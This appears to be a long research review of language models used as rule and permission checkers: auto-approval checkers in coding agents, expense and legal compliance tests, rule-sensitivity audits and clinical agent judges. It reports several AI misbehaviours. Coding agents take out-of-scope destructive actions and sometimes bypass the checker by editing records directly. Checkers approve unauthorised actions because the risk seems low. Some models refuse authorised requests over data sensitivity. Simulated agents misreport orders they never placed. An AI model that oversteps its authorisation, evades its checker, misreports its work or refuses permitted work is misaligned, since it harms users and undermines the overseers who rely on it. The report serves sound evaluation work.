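The extra facts reduced false passes only when the models also had the rule. Knowing that a file belongs to another person excludes it only if ownership is a condition. The rule can also be useless without the facts, as when a command cancels a job by its number and doesn't show who owns it. Models approved 55% of out-of-scope job cancellations under the original requests and 60% with the scope stated, but only 4% when the models could also read the results of earlier commands.

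Models responded differently to better information. In the common procedure, GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in Codex's checker, still blocked 38% of authorised actions when the scope was stated, about as many as before. Each model therefore needs to be tested separately for false fails, even after the rules are complete.

*Same Action, Different Justification* reports a similar problem using pairs of identical actions, only one of which was properly authorised. Three models given only the action scored near zero when the answer depended on the scope of a delegated permission. Another method distinguished the authorised actions from the unauthorised ones when it was given trusted records of where each request came from and what permission it carried.

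Such records suggest a way to supply facts without exposing the checker to everything the agent reads. In Claude Code, an organisation can write a small program that adds selected facts to what the checker reads. For job cancellations, the most useful fact would be each job's owner. Codex's checker, by contrast, sees the results of commands and can look things up itself, though according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* it rarely does.

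### Weighing a failed condition against low risk

Codex's checker made another kind of error when it had both the rule and the facts. It rates how well the user's request authorises each action and how much harm the action could do, and then decides. Yang and colleagues recorded these ratings for all 84 out-of-scope actions in their second run with the scope stated.

| Codex's ratings | Approved | Blocked |
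|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 6 | 0 |
| Low authorisation, medium risk | 16 | 14 |
| Low authorisation, high risk | 0 | 46 |
| Authorisation not rated, high risk | 0 | 2 |

The checker correctly rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 actions, yet it approved 16 of those 76. All 16 were among the 30 it had rated as medium risk, and for 15 of them its written reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. The checker found the authorisation condition unmet but let the limited risk make up for it. The test does not allow this, because it requires every condition to be met.

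The documentation suggests that this is partly by design. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed when the policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the checker refuses critical-risk actions. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, likewise describes a checker that can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with sufficient authorisation. Leaving aside other policy rules, the product's test is roughly

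may act = low or medium risk, or (high risk and authorised)

A user who writes "delete only Alex's files" is setting a different test:

may act = authorised and not too risky

OpenAI's version is reasonable for routine work, because users don't want to confirm every temporary file and an agent could do little if each harmless step needed express permission. But it is the wrong test once the user has set a limit, because another person's file is still not Alex's, even if it is small.

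The checker didn't follow either version consistently. It approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions and blocked 14, whereas it would have approved all 30 if it had judged by risk alone and blocked all 30 if it had also required authorisation. The phrase "when policy allows them" permits such a split, but a user could not have predicted which actions the checker would approve.

If every action rated low on authorisation had been blocked, the false-pass rate in that run would have fallen from 26% to 7%, since only the six actions rated as authorised would have passed. The number of false fails this rule would cause is unknown, because the published ratings cover only out-of-scope actions. A product could limit false fails by applying the rule only when the user or organisation has explicitly restricted the scope.

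Yang and colleagues attribute one of Claude Code's two remaining false passes to the same kind of reasoning as Codex's error. Such weighing can also lead a model to refuse an authorised request. *SudoBench* (2026) tested whether models acting as agents carried out authorised requests and refused unauthorised ones. In 22% of the failures it analysed, the model refused because the data was sensitive, for example data from a human resources department, without citing any evidence about authorisation.

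A buyer can test whether a checker weighs the conditions against each other by using near-miss cases where only authorisation is missing and the possible harm is small. Cases with severe harm would not reveal this, since Codex's checker blocked all 46 high-risk actions with low authorisation. The test is easier when the product shows the checker's reasons. In most sessions, Claude Code shows only a fixed message that the checker blocked the action. According to Anthropic, this is because the checker scores severity instead of writing an explanation.

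### Why the published error rates differ

The published false-pass rates for these checkers range from about 10% to 93%.

| Test | Actions the checker should block | Approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March (Claude Code) | 52 that a person refused or flagged | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August (Claude Code) | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues (Codex) | synthetic overeager actions | 10% | 0.9% |
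| Ji and colleagues (Claude Code) | out-of-scope actions after vague requests | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues (Claude Code) | out-of-scope actions after vague requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues (Codex) | out-of-scope actions after vague requests | 93% | 10% |

Much of the difference comes from how each test defines a wrong action. Somebody noticed and objected to each of the 52 actions in Anthropic's test, so they probably include few hard-to-notice mistakes, such as deleting a file that a colleague hasn't missed yet. AmPermBench counts every action outside the reference answer as wrong, even when the user never stated the restriction. Ji and colleagues write that their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's.

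The acceptable actions also differ. Most ordinary coding steps are harmless and match no block rule, so a checker can approve them without assessing consent. In AmPermBench, the authorised actions are deletions, cancellations and restarts, which a cautious checker could reasonably flag. The same checker could therefore have a false-fail rate of 0.4% in one test and 37% in the other. The products' models also changed between the tests, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

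The measured error rate also depends on whether a test counts actions that bypass the checker. Ji and colleagues found that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code approves without a check. Including these edits raised the false-pass rate from 70% to 81%. For file cleanup the rate reached 93%, because agents that lacked the expected command often edited the underlying records directly. An organisation that measures only the checker's verdicts will miss these actions.

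Vague requests with serious consequences also occur outside benchmarks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) based its 69 tasks on public incident reports, news stories and tool documentation, and took from each source both the damage an operation can do and the boundary it can cross. But nobody has shown how common such requests are in everyday use. An organisation can estimate this by sampling its users' requests and counting the destructive ones that don't name a target.

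### Writing the boundaries into a policy

Users are unlikely to write a full statement of scope for every request, but an organisation can put many of the limits in a permanent policy. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested how detailed such a policy needs to be. Most of the 24 models, like Jev in the moderation tests, return probabilities instead of text. Beno gave the models 2,643 synthetic actions and asked about each rule separately, such as whether the action permanently deletes data or reads passwords. One set of instructions defined each rule in a sentence, and the other added examples of what the rule does and does not cover.

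The added examples raised the share of violations recognised by each of the 23 models in the main comparison, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. Jev's share rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions on which it wrongly applied at least one rule fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The 30.6% resulted from a false-alarm rate of only 2.49% per rule, because Jev checked every action against 23 rules. If false alarms had been independent and equally likely on every action, they would have affected 44% of harmless actions, so they evidently clustered on the same actions to some degree.

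Strong models did about as well when Beno replaced the names of commands in the examples with general descriptions, and three of them also did about as well with ordinary paragraphs. These models needed to be told where the boundary was, in whatever form. Several weaker models lost accuracy without the names, so an organisation that uses a small, cheap model should include concrete commands.

The results held up on 16 new scenarios, in which Jev recognised 95.6% of violations with the examples and 84.6% without them. But Beno works for Agent Approve, whose policy engine uses such models, and AI models wrote the actions, the labels and the examples. The examples also contain boundaries that the labelling models used but the one-sentence definitions omit, so part of the improvement comes from telling the checker the rule it will be graded by, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. An organisation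 has to do the same for its own checker, and deciding where those boundaries lie is difficult.

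## Ways of working through the conditions

An organisation can have a model judge the whole test at once, ask it about each condition separately, or turn the rule into a program and use the model only to supply the facts. The model handles different steps in each procedure, so its errors occur at different points.

### Marta's late approval, three ways

This example uses the near-miss version of Marta's claim, in which she bought the ticket on 3 March and her manager approved it on 5 March. Here the policy also includes the later addition that medical leave does not excuse anyone who filed other claims during the leave.

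In whole-test judging, the model receives the policy and the file and returns "pay" or "do not pay". It has to carry out all five steps of a verdict, from finding the conditions to combining the answers, in a single response. If it overlooks the word "beforehand", or lets an otherwise tidy file make up for the late approval, the company pays when it should not.

For per-condition judging, somebody first splits the policy into seven questions, about employment, receipt, sum, approval, time, leave and other claims. The model answers each question in a separate request, and a fixed rule combines the answers:

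payable = E and R and S and A and (T or (M and not F))

The model can't skip the approval question. It should answer no, and the rule then refuses the claim whatever the other six answers are. But the model still has to notice that 5 March comes after 3 March, and somebody has to word the questions properly. If the approval question reads "Did a manager approve the expense?", the company will pay claims that were approved late, however carefully the model reads.

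In the third procedure the policy becomes a program, and the model only fills in its fields:

```
payable = employee and receipt and amount < 200
          and approved_on < bought_on
          and (filed_on - bought_on <= 30
               or (on_leave and not other_claims))
```

The model copies the two dates and the program compares them. The model could still copy the wrong date, perhaps from the approval of another trip. Whoever writes the program must also settle points that the policy left open. This version rejects an approval given on the day of purchase, which the company may not have intended, and the field `on_leave` doesn't specify how long the leave must last.

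| | Whole-test judging | Per-condition judging | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the model for each claim | all five steps | matching facts to conditions, noticing gaps | finding the facts, noticing gaps |
| Work beforehand | a prompt | questions and a combining rule | a program and tests for it |
| Requests per claim | 1 | 7 | 1, to fill in the fields |
| Errors removed | – | skipped conditions, weighing, wrong combination | the same, plus errors in comparing dates and sums |
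| Errors added | – | badly worded questions, false fails that accumulate | a mistranslated rule |

### From Chain of Logic to separate questions

*Chain of Logic* uses an early form of per-condition reasoning that keeps all the steps in one response. Its prompt shows the model one worked example with a different rule. The model then follows six steps: label the rule, facts and issue; split the rule into elements; write the formula that connects them; answer a question about each element; put the answers into the formula; and work out the result.

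On three LegalBench rules, GPT-3.5 averaged 87.0% with this method, compared with 76.3% with the best alternative. GPT-4 gained less than two points, reaching 92.3%, and two open models gained less than half a point. Removing the formula step lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the court-authority rule by about 15 points, and removing the splitting step lowered it by about 13. Two other methods, one with an example of written reasoning and one with an example of sub-questions, did worse on average than giving the model no example.

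These scores are out of date, because newer models get nearly every court-authority case right without the method. Later systems have kept the plan but moved the last steps out of the model. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) splits hearsay into separate findings, such as whether someone made the statement out of court and whether a party offers it to prove what it asserts, then applies a formal rule to reach the conclusion. In one of its examples, Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. If a party offers this to prove that Arthur knew English, it is not hearsay, because Mary's guilt doesn't matter for that purpose. The answer depends on the purpose of the evidence, which the model has to identify without help from the formal rule.

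It is less clear that separate requests produce better answers than a single request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had three inexpensive models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts on 5,003 criteria, once with a request per criterion and once with a request per text. In 16 of 27 comparisons, the two methods were equivalent to within five points. Judging all the criteria together was better in two comparisons and worse in two, and the other seven were inconclusive. On the two datasets with yes-or-no checklists, which most resemble a compliance test, the difference was never more than about two points.

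Other results are mixed. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had twelve models choose the better of two answers on five criteria. Asking about each criterion in a separate request made little difference on average when the models gave only a verdict, but lowered every model's agreement with people when the models also explained it. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), by contrast, separate scoring consistently did better.

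None of these studies used a test that requires every condition to be met, and their lists were short. With the 57 rules that Liao and colleagues used, the two methods disagreed on at least 40% of exchanges, so separate requests probably matter more for long lists. For an office with seven conditions, splitting them may not make the individual answers more accurate, but it will give the office an answer on every condition and control over how the answers combine.

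Judging each criterion in a separate request raises the cost by less than it raises the number of requests. Rao and Callison-Burch sent 4.9 times as many requests when they separated the criteria, but paid only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Either way, the model writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion, and some providers charge less for prompt text they have just processed. On a chemistry checklist with nearly seven criteria per answer, separate requests cost 2.3 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna. The ratio could be higher for long files, because nearly every request to Luna in this set-up was billed at full price for the text. The discount applies only when prompts begin with the same text, and here the criterion came first. To get the discount, an office could put the file first and the question last.

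### Fixed rules for the GDPR and the EU AI Act

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for two laws, the GDPR and the AI Act. It sorts the GDPR's provisions into four levels: whether the law applies at all, special conditions (such as those for children or sensitive data), common provisions, and general principles. The model receives several provisions per request and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each. Fixed rules combine the answers within each level, and when levels conflict, the higher one takes precedence. For the AI Act, the system uses an existing online compliance checker, converted into a series of multiple-choice questions whose answers lead along a fixed path to a result.

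The table gives the share of correct verdicts on 600 AI Act cases and 628 GDPR cases.

| Model | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 88.1% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 87.5% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
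| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

Every model improved on the AI Act, and some of the weakest improved most. On the GDPR, the ordinary models changed by about three points or less, while the reasoning models (which write out a long chain of thought before answering) lost three to ten points. DeepSeek-R1's 80.9% is only about five points above the 76% it would have scored by answering "prohibited" every time, since 478 of the 628 cases are violations.

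One possible reason is that the fixed rules treated "not sure" as "no", as they did in one failure. Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and informed its users, without reducing their rights, and the reference answer was "permitted". The GDPR requires at least one lawful basis for using personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" on consent and legal obligation and "not sure" on contract, so the rules returned "prohibited". Li and colleagues argue that the reference answer may itself be wrong. But when any one basis is enough, a "not sure" with no "yes" leaves the question open, and the system should have asked about the contract.

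The expense office's rule for combining answers also needs three outcomes. If any required condition gets a "no", the office refuses the claim. If none gets a "no" but at least one gets a "not sure", it asks. Otherwise it pays. It can't defer every time "not sure" appears, because the three models examined on this point found unknown factors in at least 98% of cases, about five or more per case. The program should try both values for each unknown and defer only if the verdict could change.

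The structure also requires more text. With GPT-4o mini, the average GDPR case grew from about 150 to 3,000 tokens (word pieces) of input and from 69 to 410 of output. Even so, GPT-4o mini with ContextLens averaged 90.0% across the two laws, against 83.8% for the more expensive GPT-4o answering directly. Three of the researchers also checked the sorting of provisions by hand, and each new law would need similar work from legal experts.

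### Thirty-six rules and eleven loan applications

Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tried per-condition judging on real files during an internship at the Austrian bank Erste Bank. Claude Opus 4.8 first extracted the rules about the content of a loan application from the 90 paragraphs of the bank's lending policy. It extracted 34 to 36 rules in each of five runs. The same 33 rules appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. Voboril kept 36 rules and stored each with its preconditions and exceptions, so that people could correct the list before using it.

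The model then checked every rule against each of 11 applications, for a total of 396 checks.

| Result | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception | 41 |
| Non-compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Manual review required | 2 |

A policy exception here is a departure from the policy that the bank may allow but staff must document. The model marked 11 of the 13 known exceptions in the applications. With so few exceptions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 98%.

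In one of the two misses, the model recognised that the exception applied but returned "compliant" because the application already mentioned it. In effect, the model checked whether staff had documented the exception, which was a different question. In the other miss, the correct result was "missing information". The new loan lacked covenants (promises by the borrower, such as keeping certain financial ratios), but the end of the application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not tell which loan they belonged to.

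The model also found problems that people had overlooked, including missing collateral. One rule requires a full environmental and social questionnaire from companies above a certain turnover and a simpler form from those below it. The model determined that one company was below the threshold and needed the simpler form, then found that the form was missing.

The study doesn't provide an error rate. Voboril reports that the system tends to flag too much, but examined only selected findings with an expert, so any errors among the 290 "compliant" results could have gone unnoticed. The other 106 results come to nearly ten per application, though related rules sometimes flagged the same problem. A reviewer could reasonably work through that many, but a fixed rule that approved only applications with 36 "compliant" results would probably reject almost all of them.

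### Writing the rule as a program

Exception chains are where a program helps most, because models have confused them and a program can evaluate them exactly. Simpson and colleagues give the general pattern as: A is required unless B applies, unless C revokes B, unless D overrides everything. An exemption is active if B holds and C does not, or if D holds. When no exemption is active, A must hold:

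if not ((B and not C) or D), then A

This is equivalent to the formula given earlier for the spacecraft pilots, A or (B and not C) or D.

In the expense policy, A could stand for filing within 30 days, B for medical leave, C for other claims during the leave, and D for a written waiver from the finance director. When Marta files on day 42, A is false, but she meets the requirement because B is true and C is false. The program will return the same result every time for the same four values, even if the supplier changes the model.

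The program will be just as consistent if somebody writes the rule wrongly. With the misreading described earlier, A or (B and (D or not C)), it would refuse every late claimant who had a waiver but no medical leave, and running it ten times would change nothing. But the error is easier to find than a model's. Four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations, so someone who knows the policy can check them all. The correct formula and the misreading disagree on only two of the 16, so a handful of test cases could easily miss the error.

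Simpson and colleagues treat finding the source text, writing the rule and executing it as separate tasks. Their system guarantees only the execution, and they call rule writing the bottleneck. A model drafts the rules, which must pass test cases written by subject experts. These tests are rerun after every revision. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes earlier systems with handwritten rules, which took immense manual effort and broke on ambiguous input or unanticipated cases.

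Once the rule exists, running it is fast and costs almost nothing. Simpson and colleagues report under a millisecond per case, compared with two to five seconds and about two cents for GPT-5.4. That comparison assumes the facts are already entered in fields. If they are in letters and receipts, a model has to extract them first, which the office pays for on every case.

Their LegalBench experiment includes this extraction step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each case and filled in the fields, and the company's engine applied the rule. They compared this setup with three models working alone, using 949 cases from nine tasks.

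| Tasks | Cases | Engine with Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with several conditions | 99 | 97% | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Six drawn at random | 850 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 60% |
| All nine | 949 | 95% | 92% | 93% | 63% |

GPT-5.4's low scores come mostly from the prompt format, as explained earlier, so they aren't good evidence of how well the engine works. Comparing Sonnet 4.6 with and without the engine is more useful. The engine added 21 points on rules with several conditions and about one point on the other tasks, most of which ask about a single clause. It helped Opus 4.7, a stronger model, less. On the full set of 94 hearsay cases, the engine raised Opus 4.7 from 83% to 86% and Sonnet 4.6 from 77% to 90%.

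The authors have a commercial interest in the engine, and they chose the first three tasks because the tasks suited it. They could also see the cases they later used for the final test while they were adjusting the hints for those tasks. The 21 points are therefore probably an upper estimate. Of the engine's 49 remaining errors, 46 were on the random tasks, where the result depends almost entirely on how the model reads the clause.

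### Writing a new program for every case

A model can also write the program itself, from scratch, for each case. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 6,232 tasks from four domains: US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law (5,314 of the tasks) and immigration appeals. The tax tasks involve either calculating an amount or deciding whether a statement about someone's tax is correct. Every task supplies the rules as well as the facts.

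Eight general-purpose models either answered directly or wrote a program in Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules, and a computer then ran the program. In a third version, the prompt also included example programs. The table shows the best score by any of the eight models on the hard subset of each kind of task.

| Hard subset | Tasks | Direct answer | Program | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
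| Tax amounts (accuracy) | 35 | 41.2 | 44.4 | 33.1 |
| Baggage fees (accuracy) | 80 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 90.8 |
| Tax statements (macro-F1) | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 48.5 |
| Immigration appeals (macro-F1) | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| Housing law (macro-F1) | 78 | 32.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |

The margins of error are mostly 10 to 20 points, so the differences on tax amounts and immigration appeals mean little. The clearest result is for baggage fees, where programs with examples beat direct answers for all eight models. Programs also beat direct answers for all eight on housing law, but even the best score is below the roughly 50 that random guessing would get on a balanced set.

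The researchers chose the hard tasks in a way that put programs at a disadvantage. They had three of the models write programs for every task, kept the tasks where at least one program failed, and removed unclear cases by hand. Programs might therefore do better relative to direct answers on ordinary tasks. For the same reason, none of these scores estimates accuracy on the full collection.

Dou and colleagues varied the models' reasoning effort only on tax amounts, where higher settings sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-5.1 did better overall than the newer GPT-5.2. Training a smaller model on the tasks improved its yes-or-no answers, but it still got fewer than 10% of the hard tax amounts right.

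The causes of failure differed by domain. In tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, over 90% of the housing errors came from applying the wrong rule. Baggage errors were mostly numerical. For tax amounts, the most common error was wrongly encoding facts such as a person's filing status. A program does not prevent any of these errors by itself, because the model makes them before the program runs.

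Some programs do not run at all, which can be an advantage for an office with reviewers because the failure is visible. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from an earlier study of tax amounts by Jurayj and colleagues. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time and wrong 24% when it answered directly. When it wrote its own program, it was right 53% of the time and wrong 13%, and gave no usable answer in the rest. When the tax rules were already correctly encoded, it was right 50% of the time and wrong only 2%. Almost half the cases would then go to a person, which may be acceptable for tax assessments but not for 140-euro train tickets.

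In their own experiments, Kordjamshidi and colleagues had models translate only the facts into Prolog; people had already written the rules. The researchers found this method more robust than asking models to answer directly when they changed the figures in the rules and cases.

The evidence therefore favours writing the rule once, checking it and reusing it. The perfect score in *Law And Order* came from a method of this kind. It matches each part of a tax form to a part of the program and checks that the program performs the calculation the instructions describe. The test used 51 returns set aside for that purpose, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, and an office processing thousands of returns would need a larger test.

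### Which procedure suits which rule

A program is the best choice for dates, sums, counts and fixed lists, provided the rule applies to many cases and does not change often. Nearly all of the expense policy fits this description. A program could also help a permission checker when a user states the scope of a request. "Delete only Alex's files in the development environment" contains two values that a program could compare with each file's record, although a model would first have to extract them correctly.

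Judging each condition separately suits conditions that can only be checked by reading, such as whether a document is really a receipt or whether a post condemns the violence it shows. It is also safer for long lists, where models tend to be lenient. But some conditions must be met by the same facts. Under the court-authority rule, for example, a model asked separately about the defendant's contacts and the origin of the claim could answer yes to both questions based on different contacts. The second question should name the contacts the model found in answering the first, or one request should cover both conditions.

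If the model has a low false-pass rate on near-miss cases, whole-test judging is reasonable for a rule that is short or that the office will use only a few times. A strong model may gain little from a more elaborate method.

Vague conditions require combining a program with the judgment of a model or a person. Suppose the policy allowed "a reasonable sum" instead of anything under 200 euros. A 180-euro hotel room might be reasonable in Zurich during a trade fair but extravagant in a village in February, and no program can settle that. The program can still include the condition as a field for a model or a person to fill in with yes, no or not sure. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) takes this approach to a Dutch insolvency rule for undoing transactions that harmed creditors. A logic program applies the rule, while other components interpret its open-ended terms by comparing the case with earlier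 ones.

The expense office could likewise give the model its past decisions on hotel bills and send unclear bills to a manager. If the model translates the policy into code, the office should check that it hasn't replaced "reasonable" with "under 150 euros". Such a program would run without errors but apply a limit that nobody at the company had approved.

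## Testing whether the verdict rests on the rule

A model can reach the right verdict without using the rule it received. Nearly every company requires receipts, so a model would probably refuse an expense claim without one even if it had never seen the policy. Refusing is correct under Marta's policy, but the model might also refuse the claim under a policy that waives receipts for sums below 150 euros, where refusing would be wrong. If all the test cases come from ordinary policies, an accuracy score cannot show whether a model is doing this.

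Changing the rule while keeping the facts the same tests whether a model's verdicts rest on the rule. The share of verdicts that change is the model's rule sensitivity.

### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

*Verdict Without the Rule* measured rule sensitivity in October 2026 with three changes:

- Deletion removes the rule and leaves only the facts.
- A swap replaces the rule with one from another field, such as a finance rule in place of a data protection rule.
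- Negation turns "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not".

Suppose a rule says that a company must delete personal data within 90 days, and a company has kept some for 400 days. The company breaks this rule but complies with its negation, so a model that bases its verdict on the rule should change that verdict when the rule is negated.

The researchers tested five open models on 3,946 cases from 20 domains, including privacy law, finance, education and platform policies. Each model answered "compliant" or "non-compliant". The first three columns of figures show how often the verdict changed, and the last two show accuracy.

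| Model | Deleted | Swapped | Negated | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Across all three changes, the models altered 1% to 9% of their verdicts. The four general models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the rule and about as often without it, with two doing slightly better without it. A buyer who saw only their accuracy with the rule would have no evidence that any of them had applied it.

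The guard model's 51% is weak evidence about guard models that accept a written policy. Llama Guard 3 has no field for a custom rule, so the researchers put the rule where its fixed list of safety categories normally goes. The model then answered "compliant" about 98% of the time.

### Easy cases and cases that need the rule

Low sensitivity does not prove that a model ignores rules. If a hospital posted patient records online, the verdict is obvious without the text of the law, so a model that read the law carefully would give the same answer as one that ignored it. Many cases in this collection seem to be that easy, since the models could judge about nine in ten from the facts alone.

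The researchers therefore selected the cases that a model judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. Each general model had 94 to 187 such cases, 2% to 5% of the total. On these cases, swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the general models' verdicts and all 49 of the guard model's.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that models use the rule when they need it. A swap removes the right rule just as deletion does, so it largely repeats the test that selected these cases. Some of them are probably borderline cases in which almost any change to the prompt would change the verdict. If the verdicts before and after the swap were unrelated, the general models' verdicts would still differ 67% to 72% of the time, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its figure. The guard model's verdicts would differ 100% of the time, so its perfect score is not evidence that it uses the rule.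 Negation changed only 33% to 52% of the general models' verdicts on these cases, no more than chance would produce.

The set-up also limits what we can learn from the study about a current system. The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so the clause that mattered was sometimes missing. The models, which date from 2024, had to answer in one word, with no room to reason or to say that they could not decide.

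Sensitivity also depends heavily on the cases. Llama-3.3-70B changed 8% of its verdicts on the main collection but 32% on a set of contract questions, where it was 79% accurate. An organisation therefore has to measure sensitivity on its own files.

Easy cases are common in public tests. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an earlier audit by the same group, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained a simple word-counting program on seven compliance benchmarks. On four of them, it could separate violations from compliant cases without applying any policy. One was AIReg-Bench, the test on the EU AI Act in which models came close to legal experts. The program was not given the Act, but it ranked a violating document above a compliant one about 96% of the time, apparently from the writing style. The models' good ratings on that benchmark are therefore weak evidence that they applied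 the Act's articles.

### Two rules crossed with two cases

Sadhu and colleagues also built a test that nobody can pass from the facts alone. Each set combines two rules with two cases. In one set, a bank may apply lighter checks to dormant accounts with balances below a limit that depends on the type of account.

| Rule | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
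| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | compliant | violation |

A model that ignores the rule gives each account the same verdict in both rows, so it gets two of the four cells wrong. Random guessing gets all four right in one set out of 16.

When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer in one word, it got none of the 200 sets entirely right. When it could reason step by step first, it got about 74% of a sample of 40 sets right. The sample is small and used only one prompt, but the difference is large. The October study tested the same model, so the one-word format probably explains some of the low sensitivity there. An office that turns off reasoning to make its checker faster and cheaper may also stop the model from using the rule.

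Making a model cite the rule does not ensure that its verdict rests on it. Latent Policy Guard, designed to apply custom policies, picked out the violated rule from a list 91% to 95% of the time. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that rule with one that permitted the conduct, the guard changed only 7% of its verdicts. *Verdict Without the Rule* tested a prompt that made models quote the relevant clause before deciding. On the cases with the lowest sensitivity, no model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

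### Newer models

No published study appears to have run the deletion, swap and negation tests on the leading models of late 2026. In the closest study, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models records of AI agents' actions and asked whether the actions were safe under a strict written policy. They then replaced the policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations".

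| Model | Verdicts changed (of 200) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% |

Of the 516 changes, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should under a more lenient policy. These models respond to the policy far more often than the older models did in the October study.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Weng and colleagues drew theirs from a pool where half the cases had different human labels under a strict and a lenient standard, so a good judge should change many verdicts. They counted the direction of the changes but did not check whether the right cases changed. A model could also change its verdicts because a policy sounds more relaxed, without checking each condition. The result is encouraging for newer models, but it does not show that they would notice a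 change from "approved beforehand" to "approved within a week".

### Faults planted in a clinical agent's work

Changing the rule shows whether a model depends on it at all, but finding out which conditions the model checks requires breaking them one at a time. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026) did this with agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. The study took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Three kinds of evaluator then checked the copies: the benchmark's original grader, a program with fixed rules, and six open models acting as judges.

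| Planted fault | Copies | Original grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
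| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader missed every skipped laboratory check because it compares answers and orders with a reference. An agent that orders potassium without looking up the patient's potassium level may still order the right dose, and its output then matches that of a correct run. The grader also missed skipped checks that had not been planted. Among 587 ordinary runs it had accepted, the rule checker found nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the lab result that justified this.

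The rule checker and the majority of judges together caught 97% of the faults, because they missed different ones. The checker had no effective rule for wrong codes, which the judges caught every time. The judges were worst at catching misreported values, but the checker caught 70% of those.

The 97% does not account for false alarms. Correct runs entered the study only if they had passed the rule checker, so the checker could not wrongly flag any of them. The individual judges wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of correct runs. The study's author wrote both the faults and the checker, and the checker might catch fewer faults if someone else wrote them.

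A judge also needs to see the evidence for each condition. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they saw the full record, they flagged 6% of the correct runs and caught most of the faults. For the expense office, a summary that only read "approved by manager" would leave out the date that decides Marta's claim.

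### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

A model can also correctly reject a case for the wrong reason. If it rejects Marta's late-approved claim because it judges the receipt unreadable, the verdict is correct even though the model missed the late approval. Right-reason scoring gives credit only when the model identifies the actual fault.

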